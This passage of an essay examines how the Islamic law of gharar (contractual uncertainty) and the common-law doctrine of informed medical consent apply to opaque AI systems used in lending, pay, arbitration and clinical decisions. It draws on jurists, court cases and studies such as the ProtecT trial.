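- **People don't need the contract.** Jurists allow *salam*, in which a buyer pays now for goods that the seller will deliver later, because farmers and traders need the money in advance.

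"Excessive" is the hardest of these to apply. The Maliki jurist al-Baji called gharar slight if hardly any contract is free of it, and excessive if it dominates a contract so much that it characterises the contract. Other jurists referred to probabilities. For al-Kasani, gharar was a risk in which the thing was as likely to exist as not, while for al-Ramli, the feared outcome had to be the more likely one. Al-Saati concludes that the degree of uncertainty can't by itself separate forbidden from permitted gharar. This seems right, because a house buyer might face a one-in-ten chance of bad foundations without the sale being a gamble in the way that a one-in-ten lottery is.

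### Carrots, lost camels and deposits

The four main Sunni schools, the Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali, agree about the pebble but disagree about many ordinary contracts. One dispute is about vegetables still in the ground. According to *Towards an Objective Measure of Gharar in Exchange* (Al-Suwailem, 2000), the Malikis and Hanafis let a farmer sell unharvested carrots, but the Shafi'is and Hanbalis don't.

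The Hanbali jurist Ibn Taymiyya disagreed with his school about selling root crops still in the ground. He argued that experts can judge the hidden part of a plant from the part they can see, and that pulling up the whole crop before the sale might spoil it. His student Ibn al-Qayyim added that experts, not jurists, should decide whether a particular sale of this kind is a gamble.

That argument also applies to opaque systems. Nobody can see a neural network's reasons, but specialists can test it on past cases and check whether it treats similar cases alike. If the results let them judge how well it will handle a new dispute, a party that relies on their judgment is a bit like someone who buys carrots after an expert has looked at the leaves. The analogy fails if the provider replaces the model after the test, because the specialists then examined a different model from the one deciding the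 dispute.

The schools also disagree about payment by result. Most allow an owner to promise a reward to anyone who finds his lost camel, but the Hanafis treat this as gharar because the searcher may work for nothing. The Malikis allow payment by result only if the person offering it gains nothing from a failed attempt. Under their rule, a landowner can't make a well-digger's pay depend on striking water, because the digging may be useful to the landowner even if it doesn't reach any.

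The Hanbalis let a buyer pay a deposit that he forfeits if he changes his mind. The other three Sunni schools reject this because the seller could keep the money and give nothing in return.

### Gifts, lots and wages

The Maliki school tolerates much more uncertainty in gifts. Someone can give away a stray camel, for instance. Al-Qarafi explained that the recipient has paid nothing, so he loses nothing if the camel never turns up.

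Al-Qarafi held that a dealing must avoid gharar if it involved bargaining or aimed to increase or acquire wealth. Afridi stresses that this test depends on what people do, not on what they call it. Malik allowed people to give away a runaway slave, but not if the giver expected something in return, because such a gift was really a sale. By the same reasoning, a lender that calls its credit check "free" but requires the customer's data in return might have to avoid gharar, at least if a jurist counted the data as something of value.

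Al-Qarafi also reported that Malik put marriage between sale and gift, because the husband must pay a dower even though money isn't the main purpose of marriage. A dower can therefore be slightly uncertain. The husband may promise the standard furnishings for a room, since what that means is roughly known from custom, but he may not promise a stray camel.

Malik even let heirs bind themselves to the result of a lottery. If two men inherited some houses and drew lots for shares set by a divider, neither could then refuse the share he drew. Malik would have forbidden the same draw in a sale, but the heirs already owned the houses together, so the lot only settled which part belonged to whom. By this reasoning, two heirs could probably let an opaque model allocate houses of equal value between them. Even a wholly arbitrary allocation could bind them, because neither would be staking his own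 property to win the other's.

Malik was stricter about wages. He held it invalid to hire an animal and its owner to reach a town by a certain day on the condition that the owner gets nothing if they arrive late, because the owner doesn't know whether he will earn the full wage or none of it. The courier is better off, since her €14 an hour is certain, but she doesn't know whether she will earn €14 or €20. A jurist would have to decide whether that difference is slight.

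### Two cloths and a pebble

Suppose a buyer pays 10 for one of two cloths, worth 5 and 15, and the throw of a pebble determines which one he gets. If each is equally likely, he gets a cloth worth 10 on average, so the price is fair, but the sale is still void.

Al-Suwailem tries to explain why with game theory. For each possible outcome, he compares what each side has after the contract with what it would have had without it. If the pebble hits the better cloth, the buyer gains 5 and the seller loses 5, and if it hits the cheaper one, the reverse happens. Neither result benefits both of them. Al-Suwailem argues that a gharar contract is a zero-sum game of this kind, with uncertain payoffs. Formally, if *a* and *b* are the two sides' net gains, an exchange is zero-sum when, in every possible outcome, *a* ≥ 0 if and only if *b* < 0.

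His own example is a lost camel worth 1,000 dinars that has a 20% chance of being found. The owner sells it for its expected value, 200 dinars. If the buyer finds the camel, he gains 800 at the owner's expense; otherwise, he loses 200 to the owner. One of them will always regret the sale, even though the price was fair.

Many contracts can benefit both sides but might benefit only one. For these, Al-Suwailem compares a party's expected gains from outcomes where both sides win with its expected gains from outcomes where it wins and the other side loses. If the first is larger, the party is mainly seeking mutual benefit.

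The economist Mahmoud El-Gamal objects to this measure, Al-Saati reports, because some zero-sum exchanges don't count as gharar and some gharar contracts aren't zero-sum. To illustrate the second point, suppose the cloths are worth 4 and 8 to the seller, but 12 and 20 to the buyer, a tailor. At a price of 10, both gain whichever cloth the pebble hits. The sale is no longer zero-sum, but jurists would still forbid it.

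The measure also leaves out how much a party stands to lose. In Al-Suwailem's example of a reward for a lost camel, the searcher spends 180 and earns 200 if he finds it. The contract passes the test because both sides can benefit. But if he succeeds only one time in five, he loses 140 on average. An app that paid couriers only for deliveries its model classified as successful could pass in the same way.

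Al-Suwailem also claims that avoiding zero-sum contracts can't make rational people worse off, but this overlooks people who dislike risk. He counts ordinary insurance as zero-sum because a workshop that pays 50 to insure a machine worth 1,000 ends up either 950 better off or 50 worse off, and the insurer loses or gains the same amount. But if losing the machine would bankrupt the workshop, it could sensibly want to buy the policy, and the insurer to sell it.

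El-Gamal's account in *An Economic Explication of the Prohibition of Gharar in Classical Islamic Jurisprudence* (2001) deals better with people's attitudes to risk. El-Gamal translates the forbidden sale as "trading in risk" and argues that this is generally less efficient than sharing risk. The buyer of the cloth could instead pay 10 for a half share in both cloths. That share would be worth exactly 10, so neither side would gamble. According to Al-Saati, El-Gamal also argues that psychological limits lead people to trade risk when sharing it would be better, so a ban can improve efficiency.

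This explains why the pebble sale is a poor bargain, but not why a buyer who understands that should be unable to make it. The explanation also applies only if the parties can share the risk. Two companies in a dispute could split the claim in half, but the one with the stronger case would object.

Another way to measure gharar is to score a contract from −1 to +1 on two scales, one for how clearly its terms are specified and one for how surely each side can deliver. The contract is valid only if both scores are positive. The pebble sale would score well on delivery, since both cloths are on the stall, but it would still be invalid because it fails on specification. For software that its managers can change, the score depends on the worst version they could lawfully introduce, not the version the customer accepted.

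The scales sensibly separate uncertainty about what you will get from the risk of not getting it. But someone has to choose the numbers, and a contract that scores +0.01 is valid while one that scores −0.01 is void. Because experts are unlikely to agree to within a hundredth, the scores are more useful as a checklist than as a measurement.

### Options that remove the uncertainty

Islamic law often deals with uncertainty by letting a party see what she has bought and then decide whether to keep it. Jurists call such a right a *khiyar*, or option. In Hanafi law, a buyer who hasn't seen the goods can cancel when she sees them. All the schools let her return goods with a hidden defect that existed before the sale. The parties can also agree on a period in which one or both may withdraw. The Hanafi jurist Abu Hanifa and the Shafi'is limited this period to three days, while the Hanbalis allowed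 any definite period.

An option to return whichever cloth the pebble hits removes the gamble. The buyer returns the cheap cloth and loses nothing, or keeps the better one and gains 5. The seller can now only lose, on average 2.5 per sale, so he will stop selling cloths this way unless he raises the price to 15, the value of the only cloth that buyers would keep. The Hanafis allow a simpler arrangement, in which the buyer takes two or three cloths home, each with its own price, and picks one within a few days.

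An option to reject an arbitrator's award would fail in the same way, but an option to reject the *arbitrator* could work if two companies first tried the system on old disputes for a month. The right to return defective goods also has an equivalent. If a company paid for the system to assess handwritten timesheets and then found that it had never been able to read handwriting, the company should be able to cancel and get its fee back, even if the provider hadn't known.

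Some Maliki and Hanbali jurists also protect the *mustarsil*, a person who doesn't know the market and relies on the other side's honesty. If a trader charges such a buyer far too much, the buyer can cancel. This remedy suits opaque pricing because it only requires comparing the price with the market price, not explaining how the trader set it.

The remedy might not help the courier much, though, even if a jurist extended it from sales to wages. Some Maliki jurists required a difference of at least a third, and the €16 an hour she received was only about 16% below the €19 that her performance alone would have earned. A pricing model that could estimate what each person would tolerate could also learn to keep the difference just below any legal limit.

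The Hanafis distinguish void contracts from defective ones, some of which the parties can repair. If they have left the date of payment uncertain, for example, they can repair the contract by setting a date. They have to remove the uncertainty, and declaring that they accept it isn't enough.

### Why agreement is not enough

Malik considered a case in which two men who owned a house agreed that when one died, his share would go to the survivor. Both knew the terms and had the same chance of gaining. He held the agreement invalid because each had made a wager on the other's death. Afridi points out that people in Malik's time already cited the maxim that Muslims are bound by their stipulations, but Malik did not uphold the agreement on that basis. Under the American rule on conscious ignorance, by contrast, the men's knowledge that they were taking a chance would count in favour of holding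 them to the agreement.

Ashhab, an early follower of Malik, gave a reason why such agreement might count for little when he discussed a person who charges a fee to guarantee someone else's goods. The guarantor would refuse even twice the fee if he knew the goods would perish, and the owner would pay nothing if he knew they would survive. So whatever happens, one of them agreed only because he didn't know the outcome. The same is true of the pebble sale, since either the buyer or the seller would refuse if he knew where the pebble would land.

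Ashhab's argument would rule out far too much as a general theory of consent. Someone who joins a drug trial might have refused if she had known that the drug wouldn't work for her, but her consent is still valid. The argument is stronger for exchanges in which each side hopes to profit from the other's bad luck, because such a deal appeals to the parties only while the outcome is unknown, whereas everyone in a drug trial would prefer to know more.

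Jurists also had a public reason to forbid such deals. Al-Suwailem quotes a report that people in Medina used to sell fruit before it ripened, then quarrel when the crop failed. Once these disputes became common, the Prophet told them to wait until the fruit showed signs of ripeness. If the rule is meant to prevent quarrels in the community, the buyer and seller can't waive it just because neither expects to quarrel.

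Western legal systems have also refused to enforce some uncertain bargains. Under the German Civil Code, a bet creates no enforceable obligation, and English law treated wagers as void from 1845 until 2007. Islamic law goes further by applying similar reasoning to sales and wages, though Sidło notes that Ibn Taymiyya would permit a contract with gharar when its benefits outweighed the harm. The parties can't make a contract with excessive gharar valid by agreeing to it, but a jurist may allow a type of contract because many people need it.

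A critic could fairly call this rule paternalistic, since two rich traders who enjoy a gamble harm nobody else when they settle a sale by throwing a pebble. The rule makes more sense for someone who can't bargain, because a protection she can't sign away is worth more to her than one the other side can remove by adding a clause.

### Credit, pay and arbitration

Jurists have widened the scope of gharar over the centuries (El Gamal, 2019, *A simple fiqh and economics rationale for mutualisation in Islamic financial intermediation*). They now have to decide how it applies to software. Islamic banks rely on boards of scholars to approve their products. In May 2026, AAOIFI, a body in Bahrain that sets standards for these banks, still had no dedicated standard on crypto-assets, so the boards extended older standards by analogy.

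Recent Islamic finance scholarship on blockchain contracts addresses a problem similar to that of black-box credit. The developers of such a contract may publish all of its code, but few customers can read it, and the managers could vote to change it next week. It therefore helps to distinguish between code that is public, code that experts understand, and code that experts have tested thoroughly. Under one proposed safeguard, any change that increases customers' risk would take effect only after a delay at least twice as long as a typical customer needs to withdraw most of her money. An AI lender or arbitrator could adopt a similar delay, though it would protect only people who were free to leave.

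For credit, whether there is gharar depends largely on when the customer learns the price. Islamic banks can't charge interest, so they often buy an item and resell it to the customer at a higher price, which she pays in instalments. Suppose a bank buys a car for €10,000 and an opaque model sets her price at €12,000. If the bank tells her both figures before she signs, there is probably no gharar in the price, just as a buyer at a market stall doesn't need to know why the seller wants 15 for a cloth. If, under the contract, the model sets the price only after she has taken the car, she has agreed to something much closer to a pebble sale.

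A bank that sets personalised prices has a weak defence if it says its model only estimates the market price. Jurists disagree about whether people can buy "at the market price" without stating a figure. Those who allow it can point out that other people's purchases provide a standard, much as a surveyor's valuation does when a contract leaves the price to a third party. But the bank's model may set a different price for every customer, leaving no common price for comparison.

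Telling the courier that the model estimates what pay she will accept would protect the company under most Western rules, but it wouldn't remove the gharar, because she still wouldn't know her wage. The company could remove it by telling her the bonus before each shift and letting her decline the work, even if it never explained the model. If the company didn't take these steps, and a court found the contract defective, she could generally claim the customary wage for the work she had already done. The rule against gharar protects her more from surprise than from a bad deal, because even if she knew the bonus in advance, the company could still use the model to exploit her reluctance to quit.

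The rule against gharar is even less help to the phone customer rejected because of her credit score. The company refused to deal with her, so there was no exchange to void. She objects to being judged by a standard she couldn't see, which a rule about uncertain bargains doesn't cover.

An agreement to arbitrate isn't a sale either. Islamic law has long allowed people to choose an arbitrator, although no one can know the award in advance. The arbitrator is supposed to find out who is already entitled to the money, just as the lot settles which heir gets which house. But if an AI arbitrator's awards had no connection to the evidence, each company would be staking its claim on chance, like the two owners who bet on which of them would die first. To tell whether the companies had agreed to arbitration or to a wager, a jurist would therefore need evidence that the system decides cases well, which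 their signatures couldn't provide.

Medical treatment shows the limits of gharar. When a patient pays a doctor, the fee and the service must be reasonably definite. But she also permits the doctor to do something to her body, and classical jurists treated this permission separately. A surgeon who operated without permission could owe compensation even if he operated well.

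## What a patient must be told before agreeing

A surgeon usually knows far more about an operation than the patient does, and it cannot be undone. Common-law courts therefore expect doctors to volunteer information that a house seller could withhold. A doctor must disclose whatever is material, meaning whatever would matter to the patient's choice. Courts have changed their view of who decides what matters, and this affects whether a doctor must mention that a model recommended the treatment.

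### From the doctor's habits to the patient's needs

In 1954 a London hospital gave John Bolam electroconvulsive therapy without a muscle relaxant, and the convulsions broke both his hip sockets. Nobody had warned him of the risk. At the trial in 1957, the judge told the jury that a doctor was not negligent if he followed a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepted as proper. This rule covered warnings as well as treatment, so a patient had no claim over an undisclosed risk if respectable doctors tended not to mention it.

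The House of Lords split over this rule in *Sidaway* (1985). *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), in which the UK Supreme Court abandoned the rule for warnings, recounts the disagreement. Lord Diplock would have left warnings entirely to medical opinion, though he remarked that a judge would want to hear about every risk and that a doctor would tell him if he asked. Lord Scarman began with the patient's right to decide. He reasoned that a doctor is concerned with health, but a patient may have other aims that lead her to a different choice.

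An American court had already reached Lord Scarman's position in *Canterbury v Spence* (1972). A surgeon had not told a 19-year-old that a back operation carried about a 1% risk of paralysis. The court refused to let medical custom set the standard for disclosure, because it doubted that any real custom existed and thought that following one would leave the patient's decision to the profession. Under its test, a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it when deciding on the treatment.

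Some patients have unusual reasons to care about a risk. The High Court of Australia's *Rogers v. Whitaker* (1992) concerned a woman who was almost blind in one eye and agreed to surgery on it. She had asked anxiously about the risks, but her surgeon didn't mention a chance of about 1 in 14,000 that the operation would blind her good eye. She lost the sight in that eye and won $808,564.38. The court extended the test so that a risk is also material if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would consider it significant.

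British law adopted both limbs of the materiality test in 2015. Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, which gave her a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician didn't tell her this or discuss a caesarean, and her son was born with severe disabilities. The risk of grave injury to the baby was small, but the Supreme Court held that the obstetrician should have told her about the shoulder problem and the option of a caesarean. It said that whether a risk is material can't be reduced to a percentage. It also held that patients shouldn't have to ask, because those who know least about a risk are least able to ask about it. A patient who doesn't know that a model read her scan is similarly unable to ask about the risks of using it.

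In *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors need only discuss the treatments they consider reasonable, provided that a responsible body of medical opinion supports their view. Neil McCulloch had been in hospital with chest pains and died the day after he went home. His cardiologist hadn't mentioned anti-inflammatory drugs because he wasn't in pain when she saw him and had no clear diagnosis of the heart inflammation that they treat. The court reasoned that a broader duty would make doctors offer treatments they thought unsuitable, and that patients might face a confusing list.

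So the patient's needs determine which risks a doctor must mention, but the doctor uses her own judgment to decide which treatments to discuss. A model could end up making that choice for her. Suppose hospital software reduces ten possible treatments to three before the doctor opens the file, and she discusses only those three. *McCulloch* protects a clinical judgment that other doctors would support, but she doesn't seem to have made one about the seven treatments she never considered.

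Legally, a doctor who breaks these rules usually still has the patient's consent. Skene (2001) explains that the Australian court called the phrase "informed consent" apt to mislead, because a patient who wasn't warned sues for negligence, while a patient who didn't consent at all sues for trespass. In English law too, consent is valid if the patient understood in broad terms what the doctor would do. Millum and Bromwich, by contrast, think a doctor who knowingly withholds relevant information can invalidate the patient's consent.

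### Is the model itself something to disclose?

In *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the law professor Glenn Cohen imagines a man with prostate cancer who can have his prostate removed or have the tumour monitored. His doctor recommends surgery and explains that it could leave him incontinent or impotent. She doesn't tell him that a model analysed his records and recommended surgery. Cohen thinks current American law usually wouldn't require her to. Doctors also rely on half-remembered lectures, journal articles and colleagues' advice, and the law doesn't make them list these.

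The patient would also struggle to win a negligence claim. The surgery is no more dangerous because a model suggested it, and if he becomes incontinent, that is a risk his doctor warned him about. Under *Canterbury v Spence*, he would have to show that a prudent person in his position would have refused the operation if told what the doctor left out.

Survey evidence gives some support to the view that the use of AI is itself material. In a December 2022 Pew Research Center survey of 11,004 American adults, 60% said they would be uncomfortable if their own healthcare provider relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatments. But the survey didn't ask whether they would want to be told, and someone can be uncomfortable with a recommendation and still follow it. Opinions may also have changed since then, because the survey took place only weeks after ChatGPT's release.

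The case for disclosure is stronger if nobody has tested the model properly. According to Cohen, the legal duty to disclose is probably strongest when the doctor lacks good grounds for believing the recommendation is correct. Spector-Bagdady and London (2025), in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, agree that a reasonable patient would want to know this, but they object that a doctor who has reason to think a tool is faulty can't make using it acceptable by asking permission. This is a good objection in ordinary care. In clinical trials, people do agree to unproven treatments, but only after an ethics committee has reviewed the plan.

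It may also be material that the model has displaced the doctor's judgment. In *Johnson v. Kokemoor* (1996), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a patient to argue that her surgeon should have told her how little experience he had with her type of operation. She had agreed to surgery by a particular person and cared how good he was at it. Cohen's patient could similarly say that he came for a specialist's opinion, which he got if the specialist studied his case and used the model as a check, but not if she only repeated the model's answer.

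Telling a patient that a doctor reviews every recommendation might not be enough. Santangelo, De Angelis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, describe a study of radiologists who read mammograms with an AI system. When the system suggested the wrong category, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to below 20%, and even very experienced radiologists were right only 45.5% of the time. A patient who hears that a doctor checks the output will probably assume that the doctor's judgment is more independent of the system than these results suggest.

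*Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* describes software that screens chest X-rays for tuberculosis in parts of Tanzania that don't have enough radiologists. In an early validation study, the software gave a randomly chosen person with tuberculosis a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it about 84% of the time. Patients can receive a result without any clinician having looked at the X-ray, and nobody tells them that software read it or how often it is wrong. The alternative may be no screening at all, which is a good reason to use the software, but patients should still be told about it. Someone who keeps coughing after a negative result might come back sooner if she knew that no doctor had seen her X-ray.

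### Cyberattacks, bias and mismatch

Kiener (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in medicine and the disclosure of risks*, argues that doctors must sometimes disclose particular risks of opaque models. He assesses cyberattacks, bias and what he calls mismatch by the ordinary criteria for medical risks, how bad the harm would be and how likely it is.

Kiener is most concerned about attacks that alter a scan while leaving the model untouched. The changes are invisible to the human eye, but they cause the model to label healthy tissue as malignant with more than 99% confidence. Some American courts require doctors to disclose only risks that are inherent in a procedure. Kiener argues that this risk is inherent, even though it involves a crime by an outsider, because even a model that works perfectly, in the hands of a careful doctor, is vulnerable to altered images.

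This shows that the risk is the kind a doctor might have to disclose, but not that it is likely enough to require disclosure. Most of Kiener's evidence about frequency concerns conventional attacks on hospital computers, not altered scans.

Kiener gives two reasons for treating a model's bias differently from doctors' own prejudices, which they don't disclose. People know that doctors can be prejudiced but tend to assume that machines aren't, so not mentioning a model's bias is more likely to leave a patient with a false belief. He also thinks that a patient who consents takes on the risk of the model's bias, whereas the doctor would be responsible for her own.

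The first reason is persuasive, at least until people become as suspicious of models as they are of each other. The second overstates what consent can do. Santangelo and colleagues find that existing law still holds doctors and hospitals responsible for how they use AI, and a patient can do much less than a hospital to detect bias.

Mismatch occurs when a model's hidden assumptions don't fit the patient. In Kiener's example, a model predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than those without it. This was true in the data because hospitals normally gave asthmatic patients aggressive treatment. But if a hospital sent an asthmatic patient home because of the prediction, the patient would miss the treatment that had lowered the risk of death.

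Kiener concedes that doctors don't normally warn patients that a risk estimate could itself be wrong, for instance because the research behind it might be flawed. But he argues that a doctor should explain how a model's estimate could fail, because she presents it as tailored to the patient, which makes it sound more reliable.

Kiener's most useful case is the model that assumes standard asthma care, because the patient may know something that corrects the mistake. If a doctor tells her about the assumption, she can reply that she hasn't had that care. If the doctor warns her about altered scans, she can do little except worry or refuse the procedure.

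### Matching disclosure to what the system does

In *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, Koliou, Kourtidis and colleagues (2026) argue that what patients are told about a system should depend on its role in their care. They warn against "AI exceptionalism", which treats every hidden piece of software as a separate matter for consent and can distract patients from what is important. They also warn against "AI normalization", which treats a system as ordinary software even when its output is uncertain or influences treatment.

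They sort systems into five levels and illustrate them with a tool for a patient considering bowel surgery:

1. The system edits text that a clinician has approved.
2. It gives the patient a fixed leaflet in plain language.
3. It answers her questions about the leaflet.
4. It tells her how likely she is to have complications.
5. It ranks her possible treatments.

A patient needs to be told individually when a system provides a chatbot, a personal risk estimate or a ranking, though this may not be necessary for routine editing. She should also learn the system's limits, how clinicians review its output and how she can ask for an alternative. These levels of disclosure come from a literature review and the authors' discussions, and nobody has independently validated them.

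The model used for Cohen's patient is at the highest level. A system can also reach that level without a change to its software. If a hospital starts operating on everyone whose estimated risk is above 20%, the estimate becomes a recommendation. Koliou and colleagues sensibly classify a system by its most influential function in practice, so the hospital would have to tell patients more as soon as it adopted the cut-off.

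*Can AI Respect Patient Autonomy?* similarly proposes that doctors explain what role a black-box system plays in the decision, without trying to explain how it works. This is realistic, since a doctor can describe the role of a system that nobody understands.

Patients may also care who does the explaining. Koliou and colleagues report a randomised British experiment with written scenarios, in which 87.6% of participants judged consent valid when AI supported the process, but only 59.5% were satisfied. Satisfaction exceeded 93% when the same exchange was attributed to a junior doctor or a surgeon. The participants only imagined a consultation, but many evidently distinguished valid consent from consent they were happy with.

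### Laws on telling patients

Some laws now require disclosure of AI use whether or not it is material in the particular case. Since 2021, article L. 4001-3 of the French Public Health Code has applied to medical devices whose algorithms learned from massive datasets. A professional who uses one for prevention, diagnosis or care must make sure that the patient knows about it and, where appropriate, about the resulting interpretation. Santangelo and colleagues explain that article 7 of Italy's Law 132/2025 requires disclosure whenever AI is used in a patient's care.

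The EU's AI Act is narrower. Under article 50(1), which has applied since 2 August 2026, people must be told they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious. That covers a hospital chatbot but not a model that only the doctor consults. A separate rule requires telling people when certain high-risk systems make or help make decisions about them. It will cover emergency triage from December 2027, but not most AI in medical devices, which falls under a different part of the Act.

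Since 2025, California has required clinics to label messages that generative AI writes about a patient's health, unless a licensed professional reads and reviews them first. The mammogram study suggests that such an exemption is safe only if the professional reads critically.

A duty to disclose every use of AI is easy to apply, and the doctor can't avoid it by deciding that patients wouldn't care. But a hospital might try to comply by adding a sentence to its admission form. Spector-Bagdady and London criticise such "front-door consent", which patients rarely read and must accept if they want treatment there. Cohen's patient would learn from the form that the hospital uses AI, but not that a model chose surgery for him or how often the model is wrong.

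### Nobody knew how aspirin worked

Suppose a model recommends surgery for a patient. His doctor tells him about the model and how well it performed in tests, but nobody can say why it recommended surgery for him. Many writers think this wouldn't affect his consent, because medicine has never required patients to know how a treatment works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane discovered its main mechanism in 1971.

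Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, review 34 publications on whether clinical AI must be explainable and largely side with those who find explanations unnecessary. The literature cites lithium, paracetamol and weight-loss surgery as treatments that patients accept even though doctors don't fully understand how they work. Blackman and Veerapen add idiopathic diseases, which have no known cause, and diagnoses that doctors reach by ruling everything else out. They argue that because patients with these diagnoses routinely consent to treatment, a black-box diagnosis shouldn't be any more of an obstacle to consent.

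They also argue that an explanation from the model would often be unnecessary or useless. If the doctor has other evidence, she can give the patient her own reasons for following the model. If she has none, she couldn't judge the model's explanation and would have to rely on how well the model performed in tests.

One reply is that a doctor who prescribes lithium knows why she chose it for this patient, even though she doesn't know how it works. She can say that she would have chosen something else if the patient were older or had weak kidneys. With an opaque model, the reason for the choice is missing. Blackman and Veerapen answer that a doctor can still check whether the model's training data included people like her patient. That is a real safeguard, but it only shows whether the model is likely to work for him, not why it recommended surgery.

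Test results also transfer less easily for models than for drugs. An aspirin tablet is the same in every hospital. A model for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during development, but couldn't grade many of the images taken in a poorly lit Thai hospital. Blackman and Veerapen attribute such failures to the model's quality and training data, and point out that even an explainable model can fail in a new setting. They are right that an explanation wouldn't have fixed the lighting, but a patient still needs to know whether anyone has tested the model where he is being treated.

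The comparison with idiopathic disease also suggests that a doctor should tell her patient when she can't explain a model's diagnosis. When she calls a disease idiopathic, she admits that nobody knows what causes it. But if she passes on a model's diagnosis without comment, the patient will assume that she could explain it.

### Reasons a patient can weigh

The aspirin argument shows that a patient doesn't need to know how a model works, but he may still need reasons he can compare with his own values. *Epistemic (in)justice, social identity and the Black Box problem in patient care* (Khan and Ewuoso, 2024) describes a model that recommends a blood transfusion for anaemia. A Jehovah's Witness would want to know which of her values, if any, the model took into account. She would want to know this even if the model were perfectly accurate, because she doesn't dispute that transfusions treat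 anaemia.

Prostate cancer raises the problem for people with more ordinary values. In the British ProtecT trial, researchers randomly assigned 1,643 men with early prostate cancer to monitoring, surgery or radiotherapy. After about fifteen years, roughly 3% had died of the disease, with little difference between the groups. The cancer had spread in 9.4% of the men assigned to monitoring and 4.7% of those assigned to surgery. But six years after treatment began, 17% of the surgery group used pads for incontinence, compared with 8% of the monitoring group.

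One man might choose surgery to halve the risk that his cancer will spread. Another might choose monitoring to avoid incontinence, since his chance of dying from the cancer is about the same either way. A model designed only to prevent the cancer from spreading would recommend surgery to both.

The second man can notice the problem without seeing the model's internal weights. His doctor can tell him which outcome the model is meant to improve, what it leaves out, and how the treatments compare on the outcomes he cares about. If she doesn't know what the model is meant to improve, she can still give him the trial's figures and explain that the model's recommendation may not reflect his priorities. This would address Lord Scarman's concern about patients whose aims differ from their doctors'.

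The trial's results would help a patient less if the model's advice depended on a rare combination of features in his scan. The trial's averages might then be a poor guide to his own prospects, and nobody could tell him whether the model had found a real danger or made a mistake. He would have to decide how far to trust the model, so its record with similar patients would matter much more.

### Consenting to a lottery

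ProtecT also shows that people can validly agree to a decision procedure without knowing what it will decide. Researchers offered random assignment to one of three treatments to 2,664 men, and 1,643 accepted. None knew which treatment he would get, but each could learn what the treatments were, that he had about a one-in-three chance of each, and that he could refuse his assigned treatment or change later. By fifteen years, about 61% of the men assigned to monitoring had changed to surgery or another treatment aimed at removing or destroying the cancer.

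Even when a model is opaque, a doctor can describe the available treatments, and the patient can reject the one the model recommends. But he usually doesn't know how likely the model is to recommend a given treatment, or how likely that recommendation is to be good. The hospital may know that the model recommends surgery to 40% of men, but his own chance of getting that recommendation depends on his records. He also couldn't tell from the 40% figure whether the recommendation was good.

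A patient learns more from the model's error rate for people like him than from its overall rate. In an invented example, specialists review the model's recommendations for 500 past patients and disagree with 40 of them (8%). For the 60 men over 75, they disagree with 15 (25%). A 78-year-old man who hears only the overall rate will trust the model too much. Under the *Montgomery* test, the rate for men over 75 looks material for him, even if it isn't for a man of 60.

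Another advantage of the lottery is that its choice has no hidden reason behind it. Researchers may use one only when doctors as a group don't know which treatment is best, so a participant doesn't give up a treatment known to be better. A model's recommendation does have causes, and some might be bad, such as a setting that favours cheaper treatments. The patient therefore needs evidence that the model chooses well, whereas a trial participant only needs to know that the draw is fair.

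Many trials also keep the treatment secret from both doctor and participant, but someone holds a code that lets the doctor find out what it was if the participant becomes seriously ill. There is no equivalent code for a model that even its makers can't explain.

A good model should choose better than a lottery, so a patient who would accept a random choice between three treatments in a trial has more reason to accept the choice of a model that specialists have tested on hundreds of similar men. This comparison supports the view that a patient can validly consent to an opaque recommendation, provided that someone has measured the model's errors and tells him the result.

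In some trials, the odds of getting each treatment shift as results come in, so that later participants are more likely to get the one that seems to be working. The researchers write the rule for changing the odds before the trial starts and can tell participants about it. A hospital that retrains its model could similarly rely on a change plan like the ones for medical devices in the United States.

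### Patients who would rather not hear

A patient can decline all this information. According to *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, a doctor doesn't have to discuss risks with someone who makes it clear that she would prefer not to. Italian law also allows a patient to name a relative or another trusted person to receive the information for him, which could suit someone who finds statistics about a model bewildering but has a daughter who understands them.

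As with the right not to know, it matters what the patient thinks he is declining. If Cohen's patient says "you decide, doctor", he is relying on her judgment. If she then simply follows the model, she has gone beyond what he asked for. She could avoid this with one sentence: "I use a computer model for these decisions, and I can tell you more about it if you like." If he says no, he has declined only the details and still knows that she uses a model.

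Doctors may also withhold a risk if they reasonably believe that hearing about it would seriously harm the patient's health. But the court in *Canterbury v Spence* said that they can't stay silent merely because the patient might turn down a treatment they think he needs. So a doctor who is sure that a model is accurate can't hide its role for fear that the patient will refuse its advice out of prejudice.

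### Care that patients are not asked about

Hospitals also use models to decide who gets scarce care, without asking patients to agree. Since 2018, a formula has ranked adults in the UK waiting for a donor liver, using 28 facts about the patient and the donor. A patient has to accept the ranking to stay on the waiting list, though she can still refuse a liver she is offered. Her agreement wouldn't justify the ranking to the patients below her.

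Spector-Bagdady and London make a similar point about software that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software is part of how the hospital works, and usually neither the patient nor the doctor can opt out. They compare it with standards for sterilising an operating theatre, which have to be good enough for everyone whatever an individual patient would accept.

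An American case shows why consent would be a poor safeguard here. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined a system that selected patients for extra help with complex health needs. The system predicted how much each person's care would cost and treated this as a measure of how ill they were. Black patients had generated lower costs than equally sick white patients, so the system underestimated their needs. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of those selected for help from 17.7% to 46.5%. A patient couldn't have found the error by reading a consent form, because it appeared only when researchers compared thousands of people.

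People still have a claim to know why they didn't get care. Sparrow and Hatherley (2019), in *The promise and perils of AI in medicine*, think that using black-box systems to control access to care raises questions of procedural justice and respect for persons. Blackman and Veerapen reply that a human can make the final allocation with the model's help and explain it to the patient. That works if the person makes the decision herself. If she assigns beds in the order of the model's list until they run out, she can only tell the patient that he was too low on the list.

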